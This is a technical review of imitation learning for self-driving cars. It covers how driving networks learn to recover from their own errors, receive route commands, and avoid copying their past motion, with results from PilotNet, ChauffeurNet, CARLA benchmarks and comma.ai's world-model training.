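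The change worked because the drivers who collected the data typically strayed from the lane centre by about 20 cm. Suppose the software shifts the view 50 cm to the right. The car then appears 30 cm right of the centre if the driver was 20 cm left of it, and 70 cm right if the driver was 20 cm right. The shift distorts both images by the same amount, but the correct paths are different. The network can therefore estimate the correct path roughly from the distortion, but it can find the exact path only by using the lane.

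This makes PilotNet weak evidence for pure imitation. The network behind the 500 km figure learned from video of human driving, but its target path came mainly from lanes that people had labelled. The failure does not show that human paths are useless as labels, because it came from combining them with warped images. But the network could not recover from its own errors without off-centre views of some kind, so the raw demonstrations were not enough on their own.

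Hand-made labels also have drawbacks. PilotNet's predicted path sometimes jiggled from one frame to the next, and the team traced this to mislabelled training data. Labellers also have to decide where the lane is. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* explains that they drew a centre line even on roads with no painted lines. The same article recommends using PilotNet as one layer in a larger system with other sensors and maps.

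The driver-assistance company comma.ai had also trained on lane labels. Its founder, George Hotz, called lanes the company's "original sin" in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023). He argued that a sensor can measure a steering angle but a lane line has no clear definition, so using one as a label breaks up the end-to-end system.

The company had the same trouble with warped images as NVIDIA, but tried to solve it inside the network. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) limited how much information could pass from the images to the driving policy, so that little information about the distortions would reach it. They also found that a policy trained by pure imitation failed closed-loop tests, even though it matched the recordings more closely than the policies that passed. In 2026 the company replaced the warped video with images from a neural network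 trained on its customers' driving. According to its release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the risk of policies exploiting the old simulator had limited the improvements its engineers could make.

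## Teaching the network to recover from its own errors

A network trained only on good driving soon drifts. comma.ai's founder recalls on his blog, geohot, that the company's first steering network drove for perhaps ten seconds before its errors added up and the car moved to one side of the lane. ALVINN and PilotNet were trained on examples of recovery made by shifting camera images, but PilotNet's networks learned to exploit the resulting distortion. Engineers can also get examples of recovery by disturbing the car while a person drives, altering the recording afterwards, having a program with access to the simulator's full state label a simulated drive, or letting the network drive in a simulation built from real recordings.

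### Disturbing the driver

Codevilla and colleagues first tried side cameras like those of DAVE-2, but the resulting policies were not robust enough. They then recorded some of the driving while a program interfered with the steering. The car received the sum of two signals:

steering sent to the car = driver's steering + noise

The noise was triangular, rising steadily to a peak and then falling back to zero. In one recorded example, it pulled the car to the right for about a second, the driver steered against it for the next second and a half, and the car returned to its course. The training label was the driver's steering alone, so the network learned the correction but not the swerve. Fresh random noise at every moment would mostly have cancelled out, whereas a slow push moves the car off its line much as a network's own errors do.

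Only 12 of the 120 minutes of training data contained noise, but they made a large difference. In CARLA, the policy reached its destination on 88% of trips in the town where it had trained and 64% in a new town. Without the noisy recordings, those rates fell to 56% and 22%. The team repeated the comparison with a one-fifth scale truck on a residential route with 14 intersections. With noise in the training data, the truck missed no turns and a person had to intervene 0.67 times per run on average. Without the noise, it missed 24% of its turns and needed an average of 8.67 interventions per run.

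Driving against strong noise exhausted the person at the wheel. The labels are also imperfect because drivers need time to react, and until they do, the labels contain no correction for the car's drift. The larger limitation is that pushing a full-size car off course in traffic is dangerous, unlike doing so with a simulated car or a model truck, and nobody would record near-collisions that way.

### Altering the recording

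In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) altered the recordings rather than the way the drivers drove. Their employer, Waymo, supplied about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. Plain behavior cloning on this data still produced a policy that hit parked cars or got stuck behind them.

ChauffeurNet takes bird's-eye views of the scene as input instead of raw camera images. A separate perception system locates the other road users, and a program draws the scene, covering 80 by 80 metres at 20 cm per pixel. Different images show the lanes and stop signs, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the other road users over the past second, and the ego vehicle's present and past positions. To place the ego vehicle half a metre further left, the program redraws the scene from there, so the images contain no leaning poles or smeared lines that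 would reveal the shift. The network outputs ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller steers the car along them.

To create a recovery example, the software keeps the start and end of a recorded trajectory and moves its midpoint by up to half a metre lengthwise and sideways. It also turns the car at that point by up to 60 degrees, then fits a smooth curve through the three points and discards curves too sharp to drive. Training on these examples teaches the network to return from the displaced position to the original end point. Each altered example has a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network doesn't learn to swerve.

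Some of the altered trajectories run into other cars or over a curb. The team kept these on purpose and added losses that penalize such driving directly. The collision loss for one future position is

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The sum runs over all pixels of a drawing W pixels wide and H pixels high. B(x, y) is the network's estimate of the probability that the ego vehicle will cover pixel (x, y), and Obj(x, y) is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. A similar loss penalizes overlap with anything that isn't road. These losses would soon become useless in training on unaltered recordings, because the human drivers never crashed and a network that copies them closely produces almost no overlap.

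When an altered trajectory hits a parked car, the imitation loss pushes the network to follow it, while the collision loss pushes the network to avoid the car. The team therefore turned off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, a technique they called imitation dropout. In half of the examples they also removed the ego vehicle's past positions from the input, so that the network couldn't simply continue its earlier motion.

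The team added these measures one at a time and tested each version in closed-loop simulation. In one test, the policy had to get past a parked car. In another, it started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend. Each test had 20 variations.

| Training | Hits the parked car | Recovers from the off-centre start |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning with past positions removed from half the examples | About half the time | Never |
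| Altered trajectories added | About half the time | About half the time |
| Collision, off-road and related losses added | About half the time | About half the time |
| As above, with the imitation loss at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| As above, with imitation dropout instead | 10% of the time | Always |

The altered trajectories clearly taught the network to recover, at least at lower speeds. They barely helped it avoid the parked car, even together with the collision loss, until the team added imitation dropout. The final version was also too aggressive in a third test, with a slower car ahead. In the two variations with the largest difference in speed, it tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. Each test had 20 variations, so small differences in the results mean little, and in some variations the car may have been going too fast for any driver to avoid a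 collision.

The plain version drove far worse than the final version, even though its predictions on 10,000 recorded examples were closer to the human's path. The final version also drove a real car in place of Waymo's usual planner and handled turns and stop signs. The evidence is a set of videos, without a count of interventions, and Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider the network fully competitive with conventional motion planning. It had trouble merging at T-junctions, partly because its input covered only 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side.

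Redrawing the scene requires an accurate perception system, and the network gets no practice with the errors that system might make when the car is in an unusual position. The other road users also keep to their recorded paths, so the network never learns how they would respond to a swerve.

### An expert that knows the whole scene

DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, supplies recoveries directly but takes up a great deal of the expert's time. In a simulator, software can be the expert, and it can use information that no camera provides. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained such a privileged expert and then a camera-based learner in CARLA:

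1. A hand-written autopilot, with access to the simulator's internal data, drove for about four hours in one town.
2. A first network, the privileged expert, learned to copy the autopilot from an exact bird's-eye map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. During training, the software shifted the map by up to a metre and rotated it by up to 5 degrees to create recoveries.
3. A second network received only the image from a forward-facing camera, the speed and a route command. It learned to match the expert's planned path on the same recordings.
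4. The second network then drove, and the expert labelled each situation it reached.

In steps 3 and 4, the expert gives a path for each of the four route commands: follow the lane, turn left, turn right and go straight. The training data therefore includes, for a car in the middle of a left turn, the path it should take if it suddenly had to turn right.

The team tested the parts of the method separately on routes with several turns, in a new town and new weather. A camera network that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of the routes. Adding the privileged expert as an intermediate teacher did not help by itself (16%). With that expert in place, letting the learner drive during training alone raised the completion rate to 64%, providing labels for all four commands alone raised it to 96%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

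Comparing against the 20% baseline exaggerates the benefit, because the autopilot's recordings contained no noise. CILRS, an earlier network that learned directly from demonstrations with noise, completed 92% of the same routes. Collisions and red-light violations also didn't count as failures on this benchmark. The gain is more convincing on a harder benchmark, where a serious collision counts as a failure. There, the new method succeeded on 85% of trips in dense traffic, compared with 67% for CILRS.

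As an alternative, Chen and colleagues tried training one network to draw the map from the camera image and another to drive by the map. The system completed 32% of the routes, or 62% with noise in a fifth of the recorded frames. The maps were good on recorded images but went wrong as soon as the view became slightly unfamiliar, so perception, like steering, has to be trained on the situations that the learner's errors produce.

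A learner also tends to inherit its teacher's weaknesses. In a later version of CARLA with different graphics and pedestrian behaviour, the autopilot completed only 59% of dense-traffic trips in the new town and weather, the privileged expert 45% and the camera network 39%. On empty streets under the same conditions, the expert completed every trip and the camera network 70%, so the network's failures there came from its vision.

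### When the expert knows too much

An expert can drive well and still be hard to learn from. Suppose it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The learner's camera shows only the van, and in most other recordings with a van the expert doesn't brake, so the learner can't tell from the image why the expert braked. The expert may also turn across traffic through a narrow gap because it knows the oncoming car's exact speed, and a learner that copies the turn but misjudges the speed will crash.

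In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mismatch matters. They restricted PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA, to information that the learner could plausibly get from its sensors. The new expert ignores road users that are outside the camera's view or too hard to see in the current weather and light, and it reacts only to traffic lights visible to the camera. It also brakes for visible hazards nearby even when its exact calculation predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across traffic.

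The team then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each expert and evaluated it with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Changing the expert raised the network's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km, where both experts scored 73. On routes of about 150 metres, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The gain on long routes is much larger than the variation between training runs. It fits the view in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the design of the training labels matters as much as the design of the network.

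With more data, more sensors and a better way of receiving the route, the learner reached 62 on the long routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to behavior cloning itself, because the learner can't return to the route after leaving it. All of its training data came from cars on the route, and it never drove during training. Earlier versions had partly hidden this problem by steering hard towards the next point on the route. When the team reduced this steering, other infractions generally fell, but the learner left its route more often.

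Driving in a town withheld from training was much harder still. On routes there averaging 12 km, the learner scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the driving score, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Even with training data from that town, the learner reached only 14.7. Generalization evidently remains a large problem even with better labels, and the changes to the expert were specific to CARLA. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach improves closed-loop driving on real roads.

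### Practising in a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next from what has happened so far and the action taken. In driving, it can generate the next camera image after a given steering and speed command, so it works as a simulator whose images look like real recordings. In 2025, Goff and colleagues at comma.ai described how to train a driving policy inside one. The company's first policy to learn entirely from generated video was in *openpilot 0.11*, which it released on 17 March 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*.

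The company trains a world model with two billion weights on about 42,000 hours of video. The model gets two seconds of recorded video and one second from later in the same recording, and generates up to seven seconds in between, at five frames per second. The current version of the policy drives through the generated scene while the software adds errors in steering, acceleration and timing. These errors make the car drift, which gives the policy practice in recovering.

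The world model also provides the labels. Its input includes where the human driver ended up, so it can predict actions that take the drifted car there, and the policy is trained to match those actions. The world model thus acts as a privileged expert for real footage, with access to future information. The mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues found could also arise here, for instance if the human slowed down for something that came into view only later.

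The benefit was clearest in speed control. The company's older simulator could show only small departures from the recorded speed, so its policies never properly learned to speed up or slow down to a sensible highway speed. On an empty simulated highway, the new policy settles at a suitable speed from a range of starting speeds. Among drivers using the test version, the mode in which the network controls speed became more popular than openpilot's adaptive cruise control. This result comes from real roads, but the preferences of supervising drivers are weak evidence of safety.

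A policy trained in a world model can also learn the wrong behavior. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that learned simulators greatly reduce the practice needed but make the policy sensitive to the simulator's errors and biases. comma.ai expects that a policy will not learn to exploit the simulator if the policy network is the smaller of the two. A version of NVIDIA's MAPA test would be a sensible way to check that hypothesis.

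### Practising in reconstructed scenes

Engineers can also rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, with the depth that PilotNet's warped images lack. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The software can then render the view from a position the car never occupied.

Image quality falls as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, which is where a policy needs training to learn recovery. *Towards Physically Consistent 4D Scene Reconstruction for Closed-loop Autonomous Driving Simulation* (2026) found that methods designed to capture changes over time reproduced the recorded views well but rendered new viewpoints very poorly. *Apollo World* (2026) also lists visible errors at new viewpoints and inserted objects whose appearance doesn't match the scene.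 A right turn where the recorded car went straight may need scenery that the cameras never captured. NVIDIA gives this example in presenting its world model, OmniDreams, which can fill in the missing view with invented scenery.

Most of the published closed-loop results concern testing. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs a scene in a single pass instead of optimizing each scene separately. Its developers ran five versions of driving policies for 20 seconds in each of 140 scenes, six times per scene, and the policies ranked in the same order as with the slower method. This shows that the faster reconstruction is adequate for comparing policies, although both methods could misrepresent the road in the same way.

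*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) combined recorded driving with a privileged expert. The expert trained by reinforcement learning in interactive worlds built from driving logs, and a camera-only policy then learned to copy the expert's trajectories. The policy achieved the best result to date on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, without learning from any human trajectory.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on whether an expert is available while the learner drives. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) recommends methods like DAgger when one is available, and other forms of closed-loop imitation when all the demonstrations were recorded in advance. In a simulator, a privileged expert is therefore the natural choice, provided that it reacts only to what the learner can sense. It can label any number of mistakes with almost no effort, but the policy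 must still work on real images afterwards.

A team with a test vehicle and a closed course can start with steering noise, since a few minutes of it may be enough and both the images and the car's response are real. If the team already has a good perception system and a large archive of drives, redrawing the scene takes less effort than collecting new data, and the redrawn scenes can include collisions. World models suit a company with thousands of hours of video and the computers to process it, especially if the policy has to learn speed control from camera images. Reconstructed scenes contain less invented imagery but keep the car closer to its recorded path. The methods also work well together. For example, comma.ai adds noise inside its world model, and Learning by Cheating shifts the expert's map.

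Extra recovery examples may not be the most urgent need, however. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), some of the researchers behind LEAD trained a camera-based policy on about 1,800 hours of public data, purely by imitating human driving, without closed-loop training. It outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 driving models in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. The training method focused on keeping the network from relying on the car's speed or on points along the route. Simulated drives based on reconstructed scenes are usually short, though, so errors have less time to build up than on CARLA's longer routes.

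## Telling the network where to go

ALVINN and early PilotNet could not choose a route at forks and intersections, because a camera image does not show where the passenger wants to go.

### Averaging over several correct actions

Suppose a road splits around a concrete divider. On a steering scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), half of the recorded drivers steer −0.4 and the other half +0.4. The images are alike, so the network has to give one answer, a, for all of them. Its average squared error is

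½(a + 0.4)² + ½(a − 0.4)² = a² + 0.16

Suppose half the recorded drivers at a fork steer left, at −0.4, and half steer right, at 0.4. A network trained to minimize mean squared error does best by outputting the average, 0, which sends the car straight into the divider. None of the drivers did that, but copying the ones who turned left would double the error, from 0.16 to 0.32. More recordings don't help, and an uneven split only moves the average. If 70% of the drivers turned left, the best output would be −0.16, which still matches neither group.

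Training on the absolute error instead doesn't solve the problem. If the examples split evenly between left and right, every answer from −0.4 to 0.4 has the same average error, including 0, which steers the car into the divider. If 70% go left, the best answer is −0.4, which follows a real branch, but the car would then turn left whatever its destination. A network that outputs several alternatives, as diffusion planners do, avoids the averaging, but something still has to choose the branch that leads to the destination.

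Averaging does less harm to speed. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that many CARLA policies slow down because they average over several possible futures. If the recordings leave it unclear whether to stop or keep going, the average is a lower speed, which is often a sensible response to uncertainty.

### Conditional imitation learning

In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues proposed conditional imitation learning, which gives the network the missing information as an extra input. They write the driver's action as a = E(o, h), where E stands for the expert driver, o is the observation and h is the driver's hidden state of mind, including the intended destination. Plain behavior cloning then amounts to

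minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), E(oᵢ, hᵢ))

The driver's action depends on h, but the policy only receives o. Nobody can record the whole of h, but the driver can supply a short summary of it, the command c. The new objective is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ)

In the divider example, half of the recordings now come with the command "left" and half with "right". The network can output −0.4 for one command and +0.4 for the other, and the error falls to zero. Once the car drives itself, a passenger or a navigation program gives the command.

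The drivers in CARLA recorded the commands by pressing a button on the steering wheel as they approached an intersection, much as they would use a turn signal. There were four commands: follow the road, turn left, turn right and go straight.

The team compared two ways of giving the command to the network. In the simpler design, the command is one more input. Small networks process the image, the speed and the command separately, and a final network turns their combined outputs into steering and acceleration. Nothing in this design forces the network to use the command. In the other design, the command works as a switch:

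π(o, cᵏ) = Aᵏ(J(o))

Here J is the shared part of the network, which processes the image and speed, and Aᵏ is a separate output branch for command k. Training adjusts the left-turn branch only on examples with the command "left", so the network can't ignore the command. But using the command to select a branch requires a short, fixed list of commands, whereas a command given to the network as an input can also be a set of coordinates.

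In CARLA, the team tested each policy on 50 trips of at least a kilometre in the training town and 50 in a new one. They also tested the two designs on the one-fifth scale truck described earlier.

| Route information | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Turns missed by the truck | Interventions per truck run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | About 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
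| Arrow towards the destination | 24% | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 11% | 2.33 |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.67 |

The switch helped the car reach its destination, but it did not reduce infractions. In the training town, the policy with the switch drove an average of 2.3 km between infractions, compared with 4.0 km for the policy that took the command as an input and 5.8 km for the policy without a command. Codevilla and colleagues point out that the policy without a command had an easier task, because it could take the simplest way through every intersection.

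Giving the network an arrow pointing towards the destination hardly helped, although the arrow was always accurate. Policies that received it eventually left the road to take a shortcut to the destination. The network had not learned to convert a direction into a sequence of turns.

### NoCrash: traffic, more data and random seeds

CARLA's original success rate ignored collisions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash. A trip ends in failure if the car has a collision above a set force or runs out of time, but not if it runs a red light. The car drives the same 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic with many pedestrians. The tests cover the training town and a new one, in familiar and new weather.

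The team also built an improved network, CILRS. Its image network is deeper and was first trained to classify ImageNet photographs. CILRS learns from absolute instead of squared errors, and an extra output estimates the car's speed from the image. The demonstrations came from a privileged expert, so bad human driving can't explain the failures.

| Traffic | 2017 network, training conditions | 2017 network, new town and weather | CILRS, training conditions | CILRS, new town and weather |
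|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 79% | 24% | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 60% | 13% | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 21% | 2% | 42% | 24% |

CILRS handled new surroundings much better, but in dense traffic it failed more than half of its trips, even in the town where it had trained. A route command settles where to turn but doesn't help with the harder problem of reacting to a dozen other road users.

These figures come from training on 10 hours of driving. With 100 hours from the same town, success in the new town and weather fell from 91% to 55% on empty streets, from 57% to 43% in regular traffic and from 25% to 13% in dense traffic. Most of the loss on empty streets came from cars that ran out of time. Many of them did so because they stopped and never started again, a failure called the inertia problem.

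The team's explanation is that the extra recordings added little variety. All 100 hours came from the same small town, and most of the driving was routine. The network also reacted better to car models and colours that were common in the recordings than to rare ones.

But more data doesn't always make imitation worse. In the training conditions, success barely changed, rising slightly in regular traffic, and the network ran far fewer red lights (27% instead of 47%). Networks that started from random weights instead of ImageNet training generally did best with 100 hours of data, but still did worse than the pretrained network did with 10. Another reason for caution about the comparisons between towns is that, on empty streets in the new town, CILRS completed 90% of its trips in new weather but only 66% in familiar weather, the opposite of what one would expect.

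Results also depended heavily on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from the ImageNet weights reduced this only to 38%, though it helped much more on empty streets (from 23% to 4%). Of two networks that differed only in their seeds, one tended to run into the car ahead, while the other often stopped for no reason. A small improvement over an earlier network could therefore be due to chance if each was trained only once.

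### Wayve's test on city streets

Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, applied the method to a full-size car in a European city. They worked at Wayve, the company behind the lane-following experiment with reinforcement learning. Eight drivers recorded most of the roughly 30 hours of data over six months, choosing their own routes. The team worked out the commands afterwards from the turns each driver took. The network controlled both steering and speed.

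The car drove about 35 km in the tests, back and forth on two routes of about a kilometre each. Neither route was in the training data, although some of the streets were. The safety driver intervened every 222 metres on average when the car used one forward-facing camera, and every 306 metres when it used three cameras. These figures exclude the runs behind another test car, which went worse. With three cameras, the car completed 70% of its left turns and 86% of its right turns.

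The single-camera network often drove straight past narrow side streets despite a command to turn. Hawke and colleagues blame the camera's limited view, which didn't include the side street or the nearby kerb. The overall rate of successful turns was about the same with one camera as with three, but each rate is based on only 23 to 36 attempts.

Unlike in NoCrash, more data clearly helped. The single-camera car drove 44 metres between interventions when trained on a quarter of the recordings, 67 metres with half, 154 with three quarters and 222 with all of them. Hawke and colleagues attribute this to greater variety, and months of driving around a real city probably were more varied than driving in one small simulated town. They also sampled the recordings so that straight driving at a steady speed did not dominate. The amount of data may not explain the whole improvement, because the smaller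 sets also left out the most recent recordings, and all the networks drove better in conditions close to those of the recording period.

This was an early demonstration that conditional imitation could steer a real car through city traffic, but the system needed three interventions per kilometre, far too many for a usable product. The commands were limited to left, right and straight, so the team chose test routes with grid-like intersections, where these are unambiguous. They said they would prefer a richer description of the route.

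### Target points and the shortcut they invite

A target point gives the network the coordinates of a position ahead on the route. This is more informative than a command such as "turn right", which cannot distinguish between two exits on the same side. CARLA's route planner supplies target points, and many policies developed in CARLA use them.

In CARLA the route points lie in the middle of the lane, so they also reveal where the lane is. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies learn to steer towards these points as a shortcut. If the car drifts, heading for the next point brings it back, even if the network has not learned from the image how to recover. They identified this as one of two hidden biases critical to progress on CARLA, so part of the apparent improvement in driving came from the route input.

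The shortcut fails when the target point is far away and the road bends, because policies that rely on the point cut the turn. For example, if the car is 20 metres before a right-angled corner and the point is 20 metres beyond it, a car driving straight towards the point would be 10 metres from the centre of either street when halfway there.

Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by improving how the network uses the image, but Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that it persisted. When the target point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the policy steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. This happened partly because the point entered the network late, after most of the image processing. Feeding it in earlier raised the driving score on long routes from 34 to 41. Giving the network the previous, current and next points raised the score to 42, but this second gain is smaller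 than the variation between training runs. KE:SAI's 2026 training recipe adds the target points last, so that the network first learns to drive without them.

The shortcut can also be in the test software. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes, has a standard controller that turns a network's planned path into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this controller often steers towards the target point instead of following the path. It does so whenever that requires a smaller steering angle, or when the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it overrode the network in more than half of all frames.

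They switched this off and retested two well-known end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. VAD's driving score stayed at 52, but UniAD's fell from 53 to 20 and it no longer completed any route successfully. For comparison, a program with no camera that drives towards the target point at a constant 18 km/h scored 49 with the standard controller. Ten routes make a small test, but a loss of more than 30 points is hard to attribute to chance, and a program with no camera should not score within five points of camera-based networks.

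The route input also differed between training and testing. In the training data, the target point was typically about 5 metres ahead and moved smoothly, but in the tests it was roughly ten times as far away and jumped by tens of metres. The command changed with the point, so a car could receive "turn right" too early, begin to turn, and then receive "go straight" at the junction. Making the test input resemble the training input raised UniAD's score to 26 and VAD's to 59.

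### How current models receive their route

According to *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), research models now receive their route as a command from a short list, a target point, or an instruction in ordinary language. A route planner derives commands and target points from a GPS destination, while language instructions can come directly from the driver. UniAD takes a command as an input, whereas VAD plans a path for every command and then selects the path for the requested command, much like the switch of 2017.

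Many networks still make little use of their commands. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the commands given to TransFuser, a network that combines camera and laser data. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four-second plans against recorded traffic. TransFuser scored 84.0 with the correct commands, 84.4 without any, 84.7 with random ones and 84.3 when the command was always "left".

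This reflects the benchmark as much as the network, because most recorded scenes have only one sensible way to go, and a network can find it from the image. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks follow commands by taking 14,918 NAVSIM scenes at intersections and adding commands for every other direction the road allowed. They counted a plan as compliant if it ended on the commanded route. TransFuser complied 67.5% of the time, and Hydra-MDP, which chooses among thousands of candidate paths, complied 69.6% of the time.

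The cause lies in the recordings, which pair each scene with only the command the driver followed, so the network never has to learn what a different command would have required. In Learning by Cheating, the simulator's privileged expert could supply a path for every command, but a recording from a real road shows only the path the driver took. Wu and colleagues created the missing demonstrations by having a simulator score 4,096 candidate paths and using the best one. Training on these examples raised TransFuser's compliance to 81.5%, but its general driving score on the same scenes fell from 83.4 to 72.6, partly because turns are harder to plan than going straight. A measure that combines compliance and driving quality rose only from 59.4 to 62.6.

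A network that follows every command will still go wrong if the command is ambiguous. In datasets of real driving, the command is usually derived from the recorded path. Hua and colleagues show an example where a car goes straight on at a roundabout but the command is "turn left", because the car moved far enough to the left on its way round. In another case, the driver changes lanes early for a distant turn while the command is still "go forward", so the network has no information about why the driver moved over.

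They suggest giving the network what a navigation app already provides: a few points along the planned route, and text stating the next manoeuvre, its distance and what follows. On NAVSIM, their own network scored 85.9 with no route information, 86.1 with a command, 87.7 with four points spaced 10 metres apart, and 88.2 with the points and the text. Because the points are taken from the centre line of the road, some of the gain may come from showing the network where the road goes, as CARLA's target points do, even though the team added noise to the NAVSIM points.

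Forks in the road still cause trouble. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a model that received the command "go straight" at a Y-shaped junction, where neither branch is straight. The model planned a path between the branches, into the area where the road divides.

A car also should not obey every command. When Hua and colleagues told TransFuser to "turn right" at a roundabout where the human driver had gone left, it planned a path against the traffic. *SafeDriveVLA* includes tests for this problem, using some commands that are unsafe in the current scene and others that would be unsafe anywhere.

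## Preventing the network from copying past motion

Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a policy that receives the car's speed or several successive camera frames can predict most of a driver's actions from the car's recent motion alone. On the road, such a policy repeats its earlier actions instead of reacting to the scene. This is called the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the driver's action in the recordings but does not cause it. ALVINN's ditch and patch of grass were also cues of this kind. Past motion is harder to deal with because a driver needs to know the car's speed.

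### Cases from ALVINN to NoCrash

The 1988 version of ALVINN received an input indicating whether the road in the previous image was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and had to output the same information for the new image. Roads rarely change from light to dark between two images, so copying the input would almost always have given the right answer. Pomerleau prevented this by setting the input to random values early in training, until the network learned to work out the answer from the image. He then supplied the true value, which helped the network choose the right steering direction.

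LeCun and colleagues showed the network for DAVE, the model truck, single frames rather than several at once. Several frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out because of the truck's own movement. But a driver's steering changes slowly, so they expected a network that saw several frames to continue the current turn and drive in circles. They reported no test of this prediction.

Using single frames did not stop CILRS, the network tested on the NoCrash benchmark, from copying past motion, because it also received the car's speed. It needed the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a car standing at a red light is nearly always still standing there in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration. This correlation causes the inertia problem, in which the network tends to keep a stopped car stopped. Codevilla and colleagues counted the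 trips on which the network did not apply the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. These trips made up a larger share when the network was trained on more data.

### Why repeating the last action scores so well

Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, and the driver is always accelerating, holding a steady speed or braking. The driver changes action 12 times in the 600 frames. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in 588 frames, or 98%. Another policy gets all 12 changes right but makes 18 mistakes elsewhere, so it scores only 97%, even though it is the only one that ever starts to brake.

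Testing on recorded driving hides this problem because the recording supplies the driver's real previous action at every frame, so a policy that copies that action is never more than one frame late. When the policy drives, it copies its own previous action, so if it starts out at a steady speed, it will hold that speed until it collides with something.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites a similar result from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove little more than half as far, with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts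 varied a lot, so their exact ratio means little.

### The brake light and the causal graph

de Haan and colleagues explain the problem with an imagined car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians. If they leave it visible, the network can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so this network never begins. More information has made the driving worse, which they regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

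Their causal graph shows where the misleading correlation comes from. It divides what the policy observes at time t into separate factors, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light and the dashboard light. Only some of these factors affect the driver's action, but the previous situation and the previous action influence all of them. Braking a moment ago turned the dashboard light on, and the pedestrian who caused the braking is probably still there, so the light and the present braking occur together. Once the policy is driving, the previous action comes from the policy, so the dashboard light is no longer a reliable sign of what a good driver would do, although the pedestrian still is.

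An intervention can reveal the difference. If someone switches the dashboard light on by hand, an expert driver doesn't brake. The method built on this idea has four steps:

1. Write each hypothesis about the causes as a list G of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every factor that affects the driver. With n factors there are 2ⁿ lists, or 1,024 for ten factors.
2. Train a single network on all the hypotheses at once. For each training example, the software picks a random list, sets the factors marked 0 to zero, and gives the network the remaining factors together with the list.
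3. Test some of the hypotheses. The network drives with different lists and collects a reward, or an expert labels the situations in which the lists lead to the most different actions.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, with one weight per factor, and choose the list it rates highest. This avoids having to try every list.

In the imagined car, the lists that include the dashboard light would tend to produce policies that hit pedestrians and get low rewards, so the light would get a negative weight.

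The team tested the problem and the method on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the policy with the extra input made smaller errors on held-out recordings but played worse. The intervention method corrected the problem with far fewer expert labels than DAgger. It also did better than randomly removing the misleading input during training, as ChauffeurNet does with past positions.

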